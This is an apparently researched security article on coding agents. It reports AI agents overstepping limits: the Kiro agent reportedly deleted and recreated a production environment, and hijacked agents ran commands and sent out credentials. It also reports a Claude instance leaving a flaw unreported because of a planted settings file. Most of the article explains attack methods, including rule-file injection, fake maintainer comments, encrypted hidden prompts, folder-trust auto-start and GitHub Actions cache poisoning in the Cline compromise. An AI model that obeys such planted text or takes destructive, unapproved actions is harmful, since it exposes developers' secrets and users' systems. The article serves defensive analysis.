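Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, reported that a project could include an MCP server and settings that approved it, so that Claude Code would start the server as soon as the user trusted the folder. Anthropic declined the report, taking the position that trusting a folder means consenting to all of the project's configuration. It considers code that runs after the user trusts the folder to be intended behavior, but treats code that runs before the user answers the trust prompt as a vulnerability, and had fixed one such case in October 2025.

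Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but says users don't know what they are agreeing to. In the version it tested, the dialog shows the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But an MCP server can read any file the user can, in any folder. Older versions of the dialog included a warning about MCP servers and an option to trust the folder with the servers off.

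Adversa AI compared four command-line agents. Gemini CLI listed the project's MCP servers by name, and Cursor CLI gave a general warning about them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI did neither. In all four, "yes" was the preselected answer, so one press of Enter started the servers.

Claude Code's warnings are also inconsistent. If a project's settings would turn off permission checks, the user sees a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Settings that approve an MCP server trigger no such warning, even though the server starts without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that extra protection on one does not mean a boundary is missing on the other. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help a developer judge which answer is dangerous.

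The vendors' position is reasonable, because a trusted project has to be able to run code, including its tests and build steps. Even if Anthropic blocked every project-defined MCP server, an attacker could put the same code in a project's tests, where it would run when the agent ran them. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

That is sound advice, but it does not describe what users think they are doing. A developer who runs a setup script knows that it is code and can read it first. Before answering a trust dialog, the same developer would have to check hooks, skills, MCP servers, editor tasks, container settings, environment variables, start-up files and ordinary programs. Datadog Security Labs calls deciding which projects to trust "hard (impossible)". It offers a search that finds many of the risky settings, but warns that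 an empty result does not prove a project safe. A setup script also runs only when someone starts it, whereas project trust stays in force while other people keep changing the project. SecurityWeek says it is debatable whether uninformed consent is legally consent.

The vendors' argument fails when nobody answers the dialog. Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips the dialog in automated runs and that Anthropic's official GitHub integration automatically turns on the project's MCP servers, so no one has consented.

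The researchers argue that nobody can review every route, but one of their proposed remedies, a dialog that lists MCP servers, covers only one route. A list like Gemini CLI's would have revealed the program in Datadog Security Labs' Codex test, but not the changed environment variable in their Claude Code test.

Adversa AI's other proposal is better. It would have Claude Code ignore project settings that approve servers or tool calls, and accept such approvals only from the user or the user's company. This would remove a route, so nobody would have to review it. Anthropic has done the same for other settings, including, in January 2026, one that let a project redirect the agent's traffic. Companies can already impose a similar block centrally, although Polyakov of Adversa AI said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that few do. The proposal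 would still leave some routes open, such as the environment variable in the August test.

Vendors can reasonably leave the trust decision to the user if refusing is practical. Codex comes closer to this because a developer can decline to trust a project and still work in it with the project's settings off. In the Claude Code dialog that Adversa AI tested, a developer could not trust the folder without also enabling its MCP servers. For an unfamiliar project, Datadog Security Labs recommends a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, where trusting the project by mistake would do much less harm.

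## Hostile text that a coding agent reads while it works

A developer who refuses to trust an unfamiliar folder blocks much of the code that could run before the first prompt. But once work starts, the agent reads files, error messages, bug reports and web pages. Outsiders write many of these, and any of them can carry a prompt injection. Unlike a hostile settings file, a prompt injection works only if it misleads the model, so it sometimes fails, and researchers can measure how often.

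### Why software projects are hard to defend

A coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in a project, whereas an email assistant could ignore every instruction in incoming mail and still summarize the mail well. As Jha and colleagues note, many tools read standing instructions from a file such as AGENTS.md, which guides the whole session. Some agents also save notes between sessions, so a planted sentence could carry over into later sessions.

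Suppose the failing test in auth.ts prints a message that a data file is out of date and names a script that rebuilds it. A good agent runs the script. But if an outsider wrote the message, running the script may be what the attacker wants. The malicious message could be identical to a legitimate one, and the model often has no reliable way to tell who wrote it or why. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the attacker's text needs no malware and can use neutral language that passes for a project requirement. A filter that looks for sinister wording would find little in such text.

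The same article collects flaws from the public CVE list, which give an idea of how many kinds of text can reach the model.

| Where the hostile text was | Product | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| A source file | GitHub Copilot | The agent changed the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval |
| A file's name | Windsurf | Data left the machine without any action by the user |
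| A message in a chat channel | Cursor | One unread message took over an agent that the user had asked to summarize the channel |
| A web page | Cursor before version 2.0 | The agent ran commands on the developer's machine without approval |

The Copilot flaw is the most useful for locating the transition point. The requirement to approve commands was a line in a file that the agent could edit. A sentence in someone else's source code could therefore lead the agent to turn on auto-approval for a developer who had never enabled it. An accurate audit of that developer's settings could be out of date within hours.

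### Hidden instructions in rule files

Cursor and Copilot both accept coding rules, which are text files of standing instructions on topics like naming and formatting. Developers share these files online and import other people's. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu et al., 2025) tests what happens when an imported rule file is hostile.

The team wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do once they are inside a system. An automated framework loaded a poisoned rule file into one of five real codebases, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task, and recorded which commands the assistant executed. Counting executed commands is a better measure than counting alarming replies, because a reply does no harm until someone acts on it.

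The success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The attacks worked on both products and with different models behind the editor, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates were similar in TypeScript and Python projects. The hijacked assistants searched for cloud credentials and for the keys that developers use to log in to servers. They also created user accounts, altered login settings, and scheduled tasks that would let an attacker return later.

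In one test, the hostile text told the assistant to find cloud credentials without saying where to look. The assistant first scanned the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the full scan was inefficient. In McCarty's rerun of the Nx attack, Gemini similarly rewrote a search command that had failed. An attacker who reaches the model through a text file gets this ability to adapt without having their own program on the machine.

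Some attacks still succeeded after the assistant's access to the terminal was turned off. They put malicious commands into the project's source code, where they would run when the developer next ran the program. This kind of attack is weaker because someone could notice the change first, and it shifts the risk back towards insecure code.

These rates are probably higher than a typical outside attacker could expect. The tool is supposed to obey rule files, so an attack placed in one has an advantage over an attack in a web page or a comment. The framework also ran without a developer who could reject an odd command. It tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102, and their makers have since replaced both versions and the models behind them. The 2026 article reports the same measurements as the 2025 publication, so the two count as one experiment.

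The experiment found the same weakness in two products and several models, so it was not a bug in one editor. Liu and colleagues call it a "fundamental architectural flaw" because everything reaches the model as a single stream of text, and the results are consistent with that explanation.

A careful reader might find the hostile text in a poisoned rule file before importing it, but a GitHub repository can expose an agent to prompt injection even when it looks clean. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated this with Claude Code. The dangers included stolen credentials and a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Checking a repository for malicious code before opening it is still worthwhile, but a clean result is weak evidence of how the agent will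 behave there.

### A comment with a false author

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop the model from treating data as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes an attack that bypasses these defences without changing the user's instruction.

A developer might ask an agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a bug report on GitHub. Anyone can comment on the public report. GitHub records each comment's author correctly, and the agent's tool passes the comments to the model with the right names attached. An attacker can't change those names, but can write a comment whose text looks to the model like the end of one comment and the start of a new one from the maintainer. When the model applies the "maintainer's" fix, as the developer asked, it runs a command the attacker chose.

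The attack got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands. In another attack, hostile text in a proposed code change imitated the result of a tool call. The agent treated the review as already done and merged the change without looking at the code.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a short formula. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the tool itself supplies, such as an author's name, and *U* the text that outsiders can write. The attacker can only ever add something, *A*, to *U*. In the usual kind of injection, the model responds almost as if *A* had been part of the instructions:

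LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In data injection, it responds almost as if *A* had come from the tool:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

A defence that only guards *I* has no effect on the second case.

Programmers long ago solved the equivalent problem in databases and web pages with a method called escaping. Structured data uses special characters, such as quotation marks and braces, to show where one field ends and the next begins. If a user types one of these characters, the software marks it as ordinary text, and the program that reads the data always follows the mark. A language model instead estimates what the data means. Choi and colleagues found that models often took escaped characters for real boundaries, and even accepted imitations that an ordinary program would reject. Escaping therefore fails because the model estimates where the boundaries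 are rather than following fixed rules, which is also why the attack works.

The team also measured success rates, on bare models and on agents with defences added.

| What the researchers tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False data in JSON, a common format for structured data, on six models | 31.3–43.3% |
| False data in the structure of a web page, on the same models | 33.3–100% |
| Ordinary injected instructions against agents with the best current defences | 0.0–0.7% |
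| False data against agents with such defences | Up to 50% |

The last figure is a maximum, and some defences did better. The percentages come from tests of models and general-purpose agents. The demonstrations on the three coding agents show that the attack is possible, but they don't provide a rate that a team could use in a calculation. The attacker also has to know how the target agent lays out its data, although the researchers say there are several ways to find out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

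This kind of attack also makes it harder for a developer to decide whether to approve a command. When ordinary injection succeeds, the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's, and the developer may notice that the proposed command seems unrelated to the request. In the bug-report example, the command is directly related to the request, so a developer who checks it only against what they asked for has little reason to refuse.

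Agents that control a web browser have the same weakness. Such an agent clicks a button by giving the identifier that the browser tool assigned to it. Choi and colleagues put a fake element into text that any visitor could post, such as a product review, and the agent clicked something the attacker had chosen. The attack worked on the Claude in Chrome extension, Nanobrowser and Antigravity, Google's coding environment, whose agent can operate a browser. The browser in such a product exposes the agent to more text from outsiders and also lets it press buttons, though a developer may think of it as a place to look things up or check how a page turned out.

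### Secrets leave Copilot CLI in 28 seconds

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported a test of GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, in autopilot, a mode that carries out steps without stopping to ask. 三村 (2026), in *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* ("Researchers demonstrate an attack that sends developers' secrets out through GitHub Copilot CLI with an encrypted prompt"), reports that Adversa AI calls the technique cryptographic context injection.

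In the test Heaton describes, the user asked the agent to read a single web page. The researchers had hidden instructions in the page, scrambled them to get past safety filters, and supplied what the agent needed to decode them. The agent decoded the instructions and carried them out as if the plan were its own. It opened .env.prod, where many projects keep the live system's passwords and keys, and the contents arrived on the researchers' server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

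The filters failed because they checked the text only when it arrived, while it was still meaningless. The agent's own work later turned it into harmful instructions, which the agent no longer treated as written by a stranger. A filter that rechecked the text after every step would catch this trick, but the attacker could look for another way to transform the text.

The result also depended on the model: one carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. The page and the agent's settings were the same, so this is good evidence that training a model to resist injection helps. But Copilot CLI can choose the model itself, and Adversa AI says that a user who leaves the choice on Auto "does not choose, and does not see" which model they get. Two developers with identical settings could ask for the same page, and one could lose the production passwords. A team that records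 only the product and its settings in a threat model could not explain the difference.

The theft would have succeeded even if it had taken longer than the 28 seconds that have attracted attention, because nobody was watching for it. But a developer who only glances at the terminal now and then can't be relied on to stop a theft that fast.

### GitHub's reasons for not calling it a vulnerability

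GitHub declined to treat what Adversa AI reported as a vulnerability. As Heaton summarizes it, GitHub told The Register that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content.

GitHub's *Raising the bar*, a post about its bug bounty programme, had set out the general argument earlier in the year. It describes a model of shared responsibility. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and does not promise that they are all benign. Users decide which repositories, issues and code to trust, and they protect their own credentials. If an attack requires the victim to seek out hostile content, for example by asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code, GitHub considers that "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". The post's common examples include prompt injection through content that the user fed to an AI tool.

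Under the same programme's rules for Copilot, GitHub does not reward a report that shows only that outside text can influence Copilot's output. A report may qualify if the injection exposes another customer's data, gets around an access policy, or causes an action without a confirmation that the product requires. When Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it, GitHub considers the outcome the user's responsibility ("Copilot proposes; you decide").

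Nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely, so if every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, every coding agent would always have vulnerabilities that no patch could fix. Counting only those in which a control failed gives engineers something to repair. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, for example, describes flaws in Copilot's agent mode that could have leaked access tokens or run code without the user's confirmation, and says that GitHub and the VS Code developers dealt with them. In Adversa AI's test, by contrast, the user had chosen a mode that does not ask for confirmation, so there was no confirmation to bypass.

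Under this definition, an injection counts as a flaw only if the product was supposed to ask the user before acting. Oddly, this means that the more freedom a user gives the agent, the fewer of its failures count as vulnerabilities. If the agent never has to ask, an injection could make it send out every secret on the machine without that counting as a vulnerability.

GitHub sets a firmer security boundary for the version of Copilot that runs on its own servers. That agent works in an environment limited to one repository, and GitHub will consider a report that it reached a secret or network resource outside that repository, or that its changes reached a protected branch without the required review. GitHub built that environment and takes responsibility for it, but users who run an agent on a laptop have to isolate it themselves. Labels on tools are no substitute for that isolation. Under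 the rules, when GitHub's MCP server marks a tool as read-only, the label is advice to the agent's host program, and GitHub does not enforce it as a limit on access.

### The reply to GitHub

In its argument, GitHub treats reading something as a decision to trust it. This is reasonable for a developer who downloads a project and runs its setup script. It is much less convincing for a web page, since people usually read a page to find out whether it is any good. Someone who asks an agent to look over an unfamiliar library may be asking because they don't trust it yet. Before coding agents, reading the library's documentation carried almost no risk, and users can't tell from the request "read this page" that this has changed.

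The user in Adversa AI's test also had very little to base a decision on. The instructions were hidden and scrambled, so opening the page in a browser first would probably not have revealed them. A user on the Auto setting also could not find out whether the model reading the page would refuse. Anthropic's defence of folder trust has a similar weakness, but there the developer at least answers a question, while Copilot CLI in autopilot reads the page without prompting the user.

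An earlier case is harder to reconcile with GitHub's own rules. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* reported in February 2026 that injected text could make the agent download and run malware without the user's approval or any user action beyond the first request. The agent seems to have acted without the confirmation it should have needed. GitHub confirmed the finding but closed the report as a known issue that "does not present a significant security risk", an assessment that users who rely on the agent to ask before running an unknown program would surely dispute. GitHub also said it might make the behaviour stricter in future.

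Heaton accepts GitHub's position that the user is responsible for what the agent reads, and concludes that the user is also responsible for what the agent can reach while reading. Heaton's other example is Codex Cloud, OpenAI's hosted agent, which companies can connect to their private networks through a product called Tailscale. Tailscale says in its guide that by default Codex could reach nearly everything on such a network, so a company that keeps the default unknowingly trusts the agent with that access. Tailscale recommends giving the agent a separate identity with its own access rules.

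GitHub's definition is a defensible way to decide which reports earn a reward, but a poor guide to risk. A problem that the vendor does not consider a vulnerability may get no patch or CVE entry, so tools that look for outdated software will not report it. The team's own threat model may then be the only record of it.

### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

Agents with defenses now resist ordinary injected instructions well. In tests by Choi and colleagues, at most 0.7% of these attacks succeeded. A developer could reasonably ask whether that rate is low enough to stop worrying.

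The risk from hostile text depends partly on how many agents read it. An attacker who puts a hostile passage on a popular page doesn't need any particular agent to follow it. If a thousand agents read the page and each has a 0.7% chance of following the passage, about seven will, and writing it takes the same effort however many agents read it. Each developer's chance of being affected is small, but a company with several hundred developers is much more likely to have at least one who is. A team can convert a rate per attempt into a yearly risk only if it knows roughly how many hostile passages its agents read, and very few teams do.

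Attackers can also try more than once. If an attack on the weaker model in Adversa AI's test succeeds half the time, at least one of two attempts will succeed three times out of four, assuming the attempts are independent. The wording can also matter a lot. In McCarty's test on the Nx malware, Claude never obeyed one version of the request and obeyed another every time. An attacker who can run the same agent may test attacks privately until one works and only then publish it.

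The more serious limitation is that a measured rate covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. The same defended agents that stopped at least 99.3% of injected instructions let through up to half of the false-data attacks, which their defences were not built to stop. A team that had read only the result for injected instructions would have concluded that its agent was nearly immune.

If a file permission denies a program access to a file, repeating or rewording the request makes no difference. Operating systems have bugs, but engineers can find and fix a particular bug. Jha and colleagues observe that most proposed defences for coding agents rely on the model's judgement, which offers no comparable assurance.

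Robustness is still useful. The two models that refused Adversa AI's page would have protected a real user that day, and an attack that fails 99 times in 100 takes more attempts and is more likely to be noticed than one that fails half the time. A team should choose the more robust model where it can, which is a good reason to follow Heaton's advice and not leave model selection on Auto. But it should not give the agent access to something on the assumption that the model will refuse to misuse it.

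### How often attackers do this

In all the tests described so far, researchers wrote the attack, prepared the target and knew when to look. These tests show that an attack can work, but not how many developers have been victims. An 84% success rate in an experiment can't be used to estimate the share of developers who will meet such an attack.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The SANDWORM_MODE packages of February 2026 used injection to make developers' assistants hand over keys, and in the same month an attacker used it against an automated pipeline in the Cline compromise. Liu and colleagues also cite Snyk's scan of 3,984 agent skills from public registries. Skills are add-ons that consist largely of written instructions. Snyk found critical security issues in 13.4% of those it scanned. Of the skills it confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional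 malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

The Snyk figures cover the skills that were available and don't measure how many people installed the bad ones or lost anything. The 13.4% includes skills with serious faults as well as skills written to do harm. The high share of combined attacks suggests that attackers treat injection as one method among several, which fits the Nx case, where ordinary code did most of the stealing.

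The small number of known victims isn't very reassuring either. Wiz and GitGuardian could count the results of the Nx attack because the malware published what it stole. A successful injection may leave only a session in which the agent read a page, opened a file and made a network connection, all of which agents do routinely. In Adversa AI's test, the user saw no sign of the theft. A developer whose keys were stolen this way might learn of it weeks later, from a cloud bill or an intruder, and have no reason to connect it with a page the agent had read.

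A team therefore has to decide without knowing how often the attack happens or how often its own agent would resist, but it can find out what is on the laptop. The attack on Copilot CLI was worth carrying out because the agent could read a file containing production passwords. Heaton recommends keeping such passwords in a secrets manager and giving laptops only credentials for development systems. The same attack could still have misled the model, but the attacker would have received only the password to a test database.

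## A coding agent in a build pipeline: the Cline compromise of February 2026

A developer can keep production passwords off a laptop, as Heaton advises, but a build pipeline that publishes software must be able to use the publishing keys. Many projects now run coding agents in their pipelines, usually to review proposed code changes or sort bug reports. Nobody watches these agents work, and on a public project they read text from anyone with a GitHub account.

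Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers added another company's agent to their pipeline. Eight weeks later, someone outside the project published an unauthorized version of Cline.

### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

GitHub users report bugs by opening an issue, a page with a title, a description and comments. From 21 December 2025, each new issue in Cline's project started an automated job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines. The job ran Claude Code to do triage, the first sorting of reports, by analysing the issue and replying.

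Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) attributes the compromise to two settings. One let any GitHub user trigger the job, and the other let the agent run shell commands. Cline compares the result to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

Anthropic's software for running Claude Code on GitHub Actions normally responds only to people who can already change the project's code. Cline's maintainers had an understandable reason to turn that restriction off, since most bug reports come from outsiders. But Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido on 4 December, had already called the same setting "extremely dangerous".

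Daelman described a pattern in which a project copies outsiders' text into an agent's prompt and gives the agent tools and access tokens. Aikido tested it on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI project, using dummy keys. A malicious issue led the agent to write its own tokens into the issue's text, which anyone could read on a public project. Google fixed the fault within four days, and Aikido found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido has a commercial interest in reporting such faults because it sells a scanner for them, but Google's quick fix suggests this one was real.

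Unlike the Gemini agent, which held the tokens it leaked, Cline's triage agent never held the publishing keys, so limiting what the agent held was not enough to protect them.

### From an issue title to the publishing keys

Cline had restricted the triage job's GitHub token so that it could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. The job's only other secret was an Anthropic API key. Anyone who checked these permissions would have expected a takeover of the job to result only in vandalised issues and an API bill.

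Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* how an attacker could get much further. The job copied the issue's title into the prompt, so an attacker could write a title asking the agent to install a package before continuing. The package could run a script during installation, as in the Nx attack, before the agent had a chance to inspect the code. The Nx attacker had also started with a title, but that title had to contain working shell commands, whereas a plausible English sentence was enough for Cline's agent.

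The next step used the GitHub Actions cache, which stores copies of downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. At the time, any job running on a project's main branch could read and write the same cache, even if its configuration never mentioned caching. Cline's triage job and the job that published a nightly test version of Cline both ran on the main branch. An attacker who controlled the triage job could overfill the cache to force out the real files, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load the altered files as if it had saved them itself and run the attacker's code, which would have access to the publishing keys.

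The keys for nightly releases could also publish regular ones. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, issued keys that covered a publisher rather than a single extension. The npm key covered only one package, but Cline used that package for both nightly and regular versions. Cline told Khan that regular releases needed a maintainer's approval. The nightly job ran on a timer without requiring approval.

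The triage agent could therefore publish Cline to npm and both marketplaces, although no setting gave it that power. The permission lists for both jobs were accurate, but neither included the cache that connected them. Microsoft (2026) warns that a pipeline machine may receive cloud credentials, publishing tokens and other companies' API keys. If the team had checked Cline's triage machine for those, they would have found very little. They would also have had to check what the machine could write to, and which jobs would later rely on what it wrote.

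### The unanswered report and the wrong token

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's maintainers add the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only an automatic ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing a prompt injection |
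| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its keys, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX keys. Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old keys |
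| 17 February | Someone uses the remaining npm token to publish Cline CLI 2.3.0, which stays up for about eight hours |

Cline had checked its work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether an old key has stopped working.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that earlier releases had used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package from a particular pipeline without a long-lived token. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account. Cline had adopted the safer method but still allowed publishing by token. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), advises projects to adopt trusted publishing and also disable publishing by token.

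StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the release. Socket, in a report listed by the AI Incident Database, put the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. So the release seems to have reached about as many machines as any other version would have in that time. Build machines download packages too, so fewer than 4,000 developers may have been affected.

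### Why Cline called the payload benign

The program in version 2.3.0 was identical to the one in the previous release. The intruder added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline calls this payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and says the intruder delivered no malicious code and took no user data.

Likhith calls OpenClaw a "particularly dangerous payload". It has broad access to the terminal and disk, and it can run a background service that survives a restart. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw that let attackers take control of the service. But according to Plate, the unauthorised release neither installed nor started that service, so OpenClaw seems to have sat idle on most victims' machines. The flaw probably didn't apply either, because it affected versions before 2026.1.29 and the release fetched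 the latest version in mid-February.

OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, nevertheless has entries from Amazon and GitHub that list the release as malicious. The label is reasonable because the package installs an agent that users did not ask for, regardless of what the agent does afterward.

Sources also disagree about severity. GitHub's advisory rates the incident low, while Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, argues that "this is as high as it gets". The low rating fits the damage done, but the intruder chose a harmless payload and could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer. A threat model has to cover what the token allowed. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also distinguishes the actual damage from the possible damage, although Snyk has a security partnership with Cline. It considers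 the worst possible outcome to be a tampered editor extension that updates itself on millions of machines. Cline replaced the marketplace keys on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised extension releases.

### What is proved about the intruder

Khan showed that the first step worked in a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran the test code in every attempt. Khan had used the cache technique successfully in other projects but did not try the full attack chain on Cline's live pipeline.

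It is also certain that someone had a working npm token on 17 February, but less clear how they got it. Khan says only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Cline's post-mortem describes the flaw in detail and says that a third party used the token, but doesn't explain how they obtained it. The Hacker News and Snyk both present the connection between the flaw and the token as fact.

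The best evidence for this is a deleted issue that Bargury recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had opened it in Cline's real repository on 28 January, and its title closely copied one of Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a publicly visible copy of the repository, so the attacker probably found the technique there before Khan published anything about it. The attacker's account, whose name imitated GitHub's own automation, had targeted another company's pipeline the day before. Bargury concludes that its owner was probably a bug hunter.

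The later events fit this account. Within days, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan associates with a poisoned cache. The anonymous person who wrote to Khan on 10 February said that the stolen npm key still worked. An npm key did still work, though Cline believed otherwise.

But the issue contained instructions for the agent to fetch code that downloaded a script, which Bargury could not recover. Bargury's report contains no evidence that the token left the pipeline and no direct link between the January account and the February release. The prompt injection is the most likely route, and Khan, Cline and Bargury suggest no other. Teams can still learn from the case, because the route was open from 21 December whether or not this intruder used it.

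### The change that crossed the line

Cline passed the transition point when its maintainers added the triage job on 21 December. The nightly job already ran unattended, relied on the cache and had the keys to publish regular releases. The new job let outsiders run code that could alter that cache. After that, an issue could lead to a release without any maintainer making a decision.

An earlier change at GitHub had made the attack easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day. It then began clearing them immediately, which let an attacker replace the files within minutes. Cline's maintainers would not have found that change by reviewing their own settings.

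Keeping the default limit on who could trigger the agent would have shut out most strangers, but the agent would then not have responded to most bug reports. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, also found that an outsider could get round the limit with a GitHub App, a kind of automated account. Anthropic fixed that bypass on 16 January.

Removing the agent's shell access would have been better, because sorting issues does not require it and Khan's attack could not have started without a way to run commands. But the host program has to enforce that limit, and RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

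The best single change would have been to stop the release jobs from using the cache. An attacker with complete control of the triage agent could not then have used it to reach the publishing keys, though builds would have been slightly slower. Khan recommended this, and Cline did it on 9 February. The change would also have protected the keys from other faulty jobs. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan used the same cache technique after getting in through an ordinary script injection rather than an AI agent.

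The token may already have been stolen by 9 February. Deleting the right token that day would still have prevented the unauthorised release, but only because the intruder had waited to use it.

### Later agents with the same weakness

RyotaK found a similar mistake in Anthropic's own triage job and in the example Anthropic published for other projects. Both let any GitHub user trigger the agent, and many projects copied the weakness. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Cline's GitHub token was limited in roughly that way.

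RyotaK also showed how an attacker could use permission to edit issues to instruct a second, more privileged agent. After stealing the triage job's token, the attacker could wait for a maintainer to open an issue that called on that agent, then rewrite the issue before the agent read it. The agent would treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's. The issue connected the two jobs, much as the cache had at Cline. Anthropic has since made several fixes, including making the agent ignore issues edited after the job starts.

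In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses in 13,392 automated workflows that used AI and confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 of them (3.7%). In 86.5% of those cases, the hostile text could arrive in an issue's title or description. Of the 1,033 reusable AI components they examined, only 21 let a project control who could call them. Many of the 496 cases would let an outsider do little more than change a label, and the study did not cover cache poisoning. The number of projects whose publishing keys were exposed could therefore be much smaller than 496, and the scan may have missed some of those projects.

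One of the 496 was the job that labels issues for OpenAI's Codex. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes an attack that started from this job and went from prompt injection through a sandbox escape and a poisoned cache towards the Codex package on npm. This is the closest repeat of the Cline pattern, although the attacker also had to escape a sandbox.

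Levi's *GitLost* describes a related weakness in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. A hostile issue in a company's public repository could make the agent leak data from the company's private ones. The attacker gained access to private data rather than to keys for publishing software, but in both cases strangers could send text to an agent that had access they lacked.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that jobs outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This closes the most direct version of the cache route and would have broken the attack chain at Cline. The November article on Codex does not by itself show that the change failed, because researchers often publish months after they test. GitHub also lets projects limit each job's cache access and specify who may start a workflow. Teams still have to check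 what else their jobs share.

### Better models and the cost of other defences

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's Claude Code component in September 2026. It tested attacks on agents in real, temporary GitHub projects because simulated tests had missed most of the attacks that worked there.

Newer models usually resisted instructions in an issue or in the description of a proposed change. Most obeyed instructions that an outsider put in a settings file, such as CLAUDE.md, within the change. The pipeline loaded that file as if the project's owners had written it. In one test, the file contained an instruction not to comment on a certain kind of security check, and Claude failed to report a flaw that it had caught without the file. Both settings-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models, while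 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. The team ran each attack only five times, so even no successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%.

They also measured how much the defences reduced usefulness. The attacks in this comparison came through proposed code changes and did not include cache poisoning.

| Defence | Normal reviews that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
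|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Do not leave the GitHub token in the project folder | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove text files such as CLAUDE.md before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |

The first defence has no drawbacks, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, whether or not it uses an agent. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports. Cline has removed its triage agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access.

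## Coding agents with production access: the AWS outage and the PocketOS deletion

Cline's triage agent was dangerous because strangers could give it instructions. In the AWS and PocketOS incidents, no attacker was involved, and only the company's own staff instructed the agent. The work was routine, but AWS had a 13-hour outage and PocketOS lost its production database for days.

### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

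In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which lets customers of Amazon's cloud business track their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to the outage.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers and settings the service ran on. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require it.

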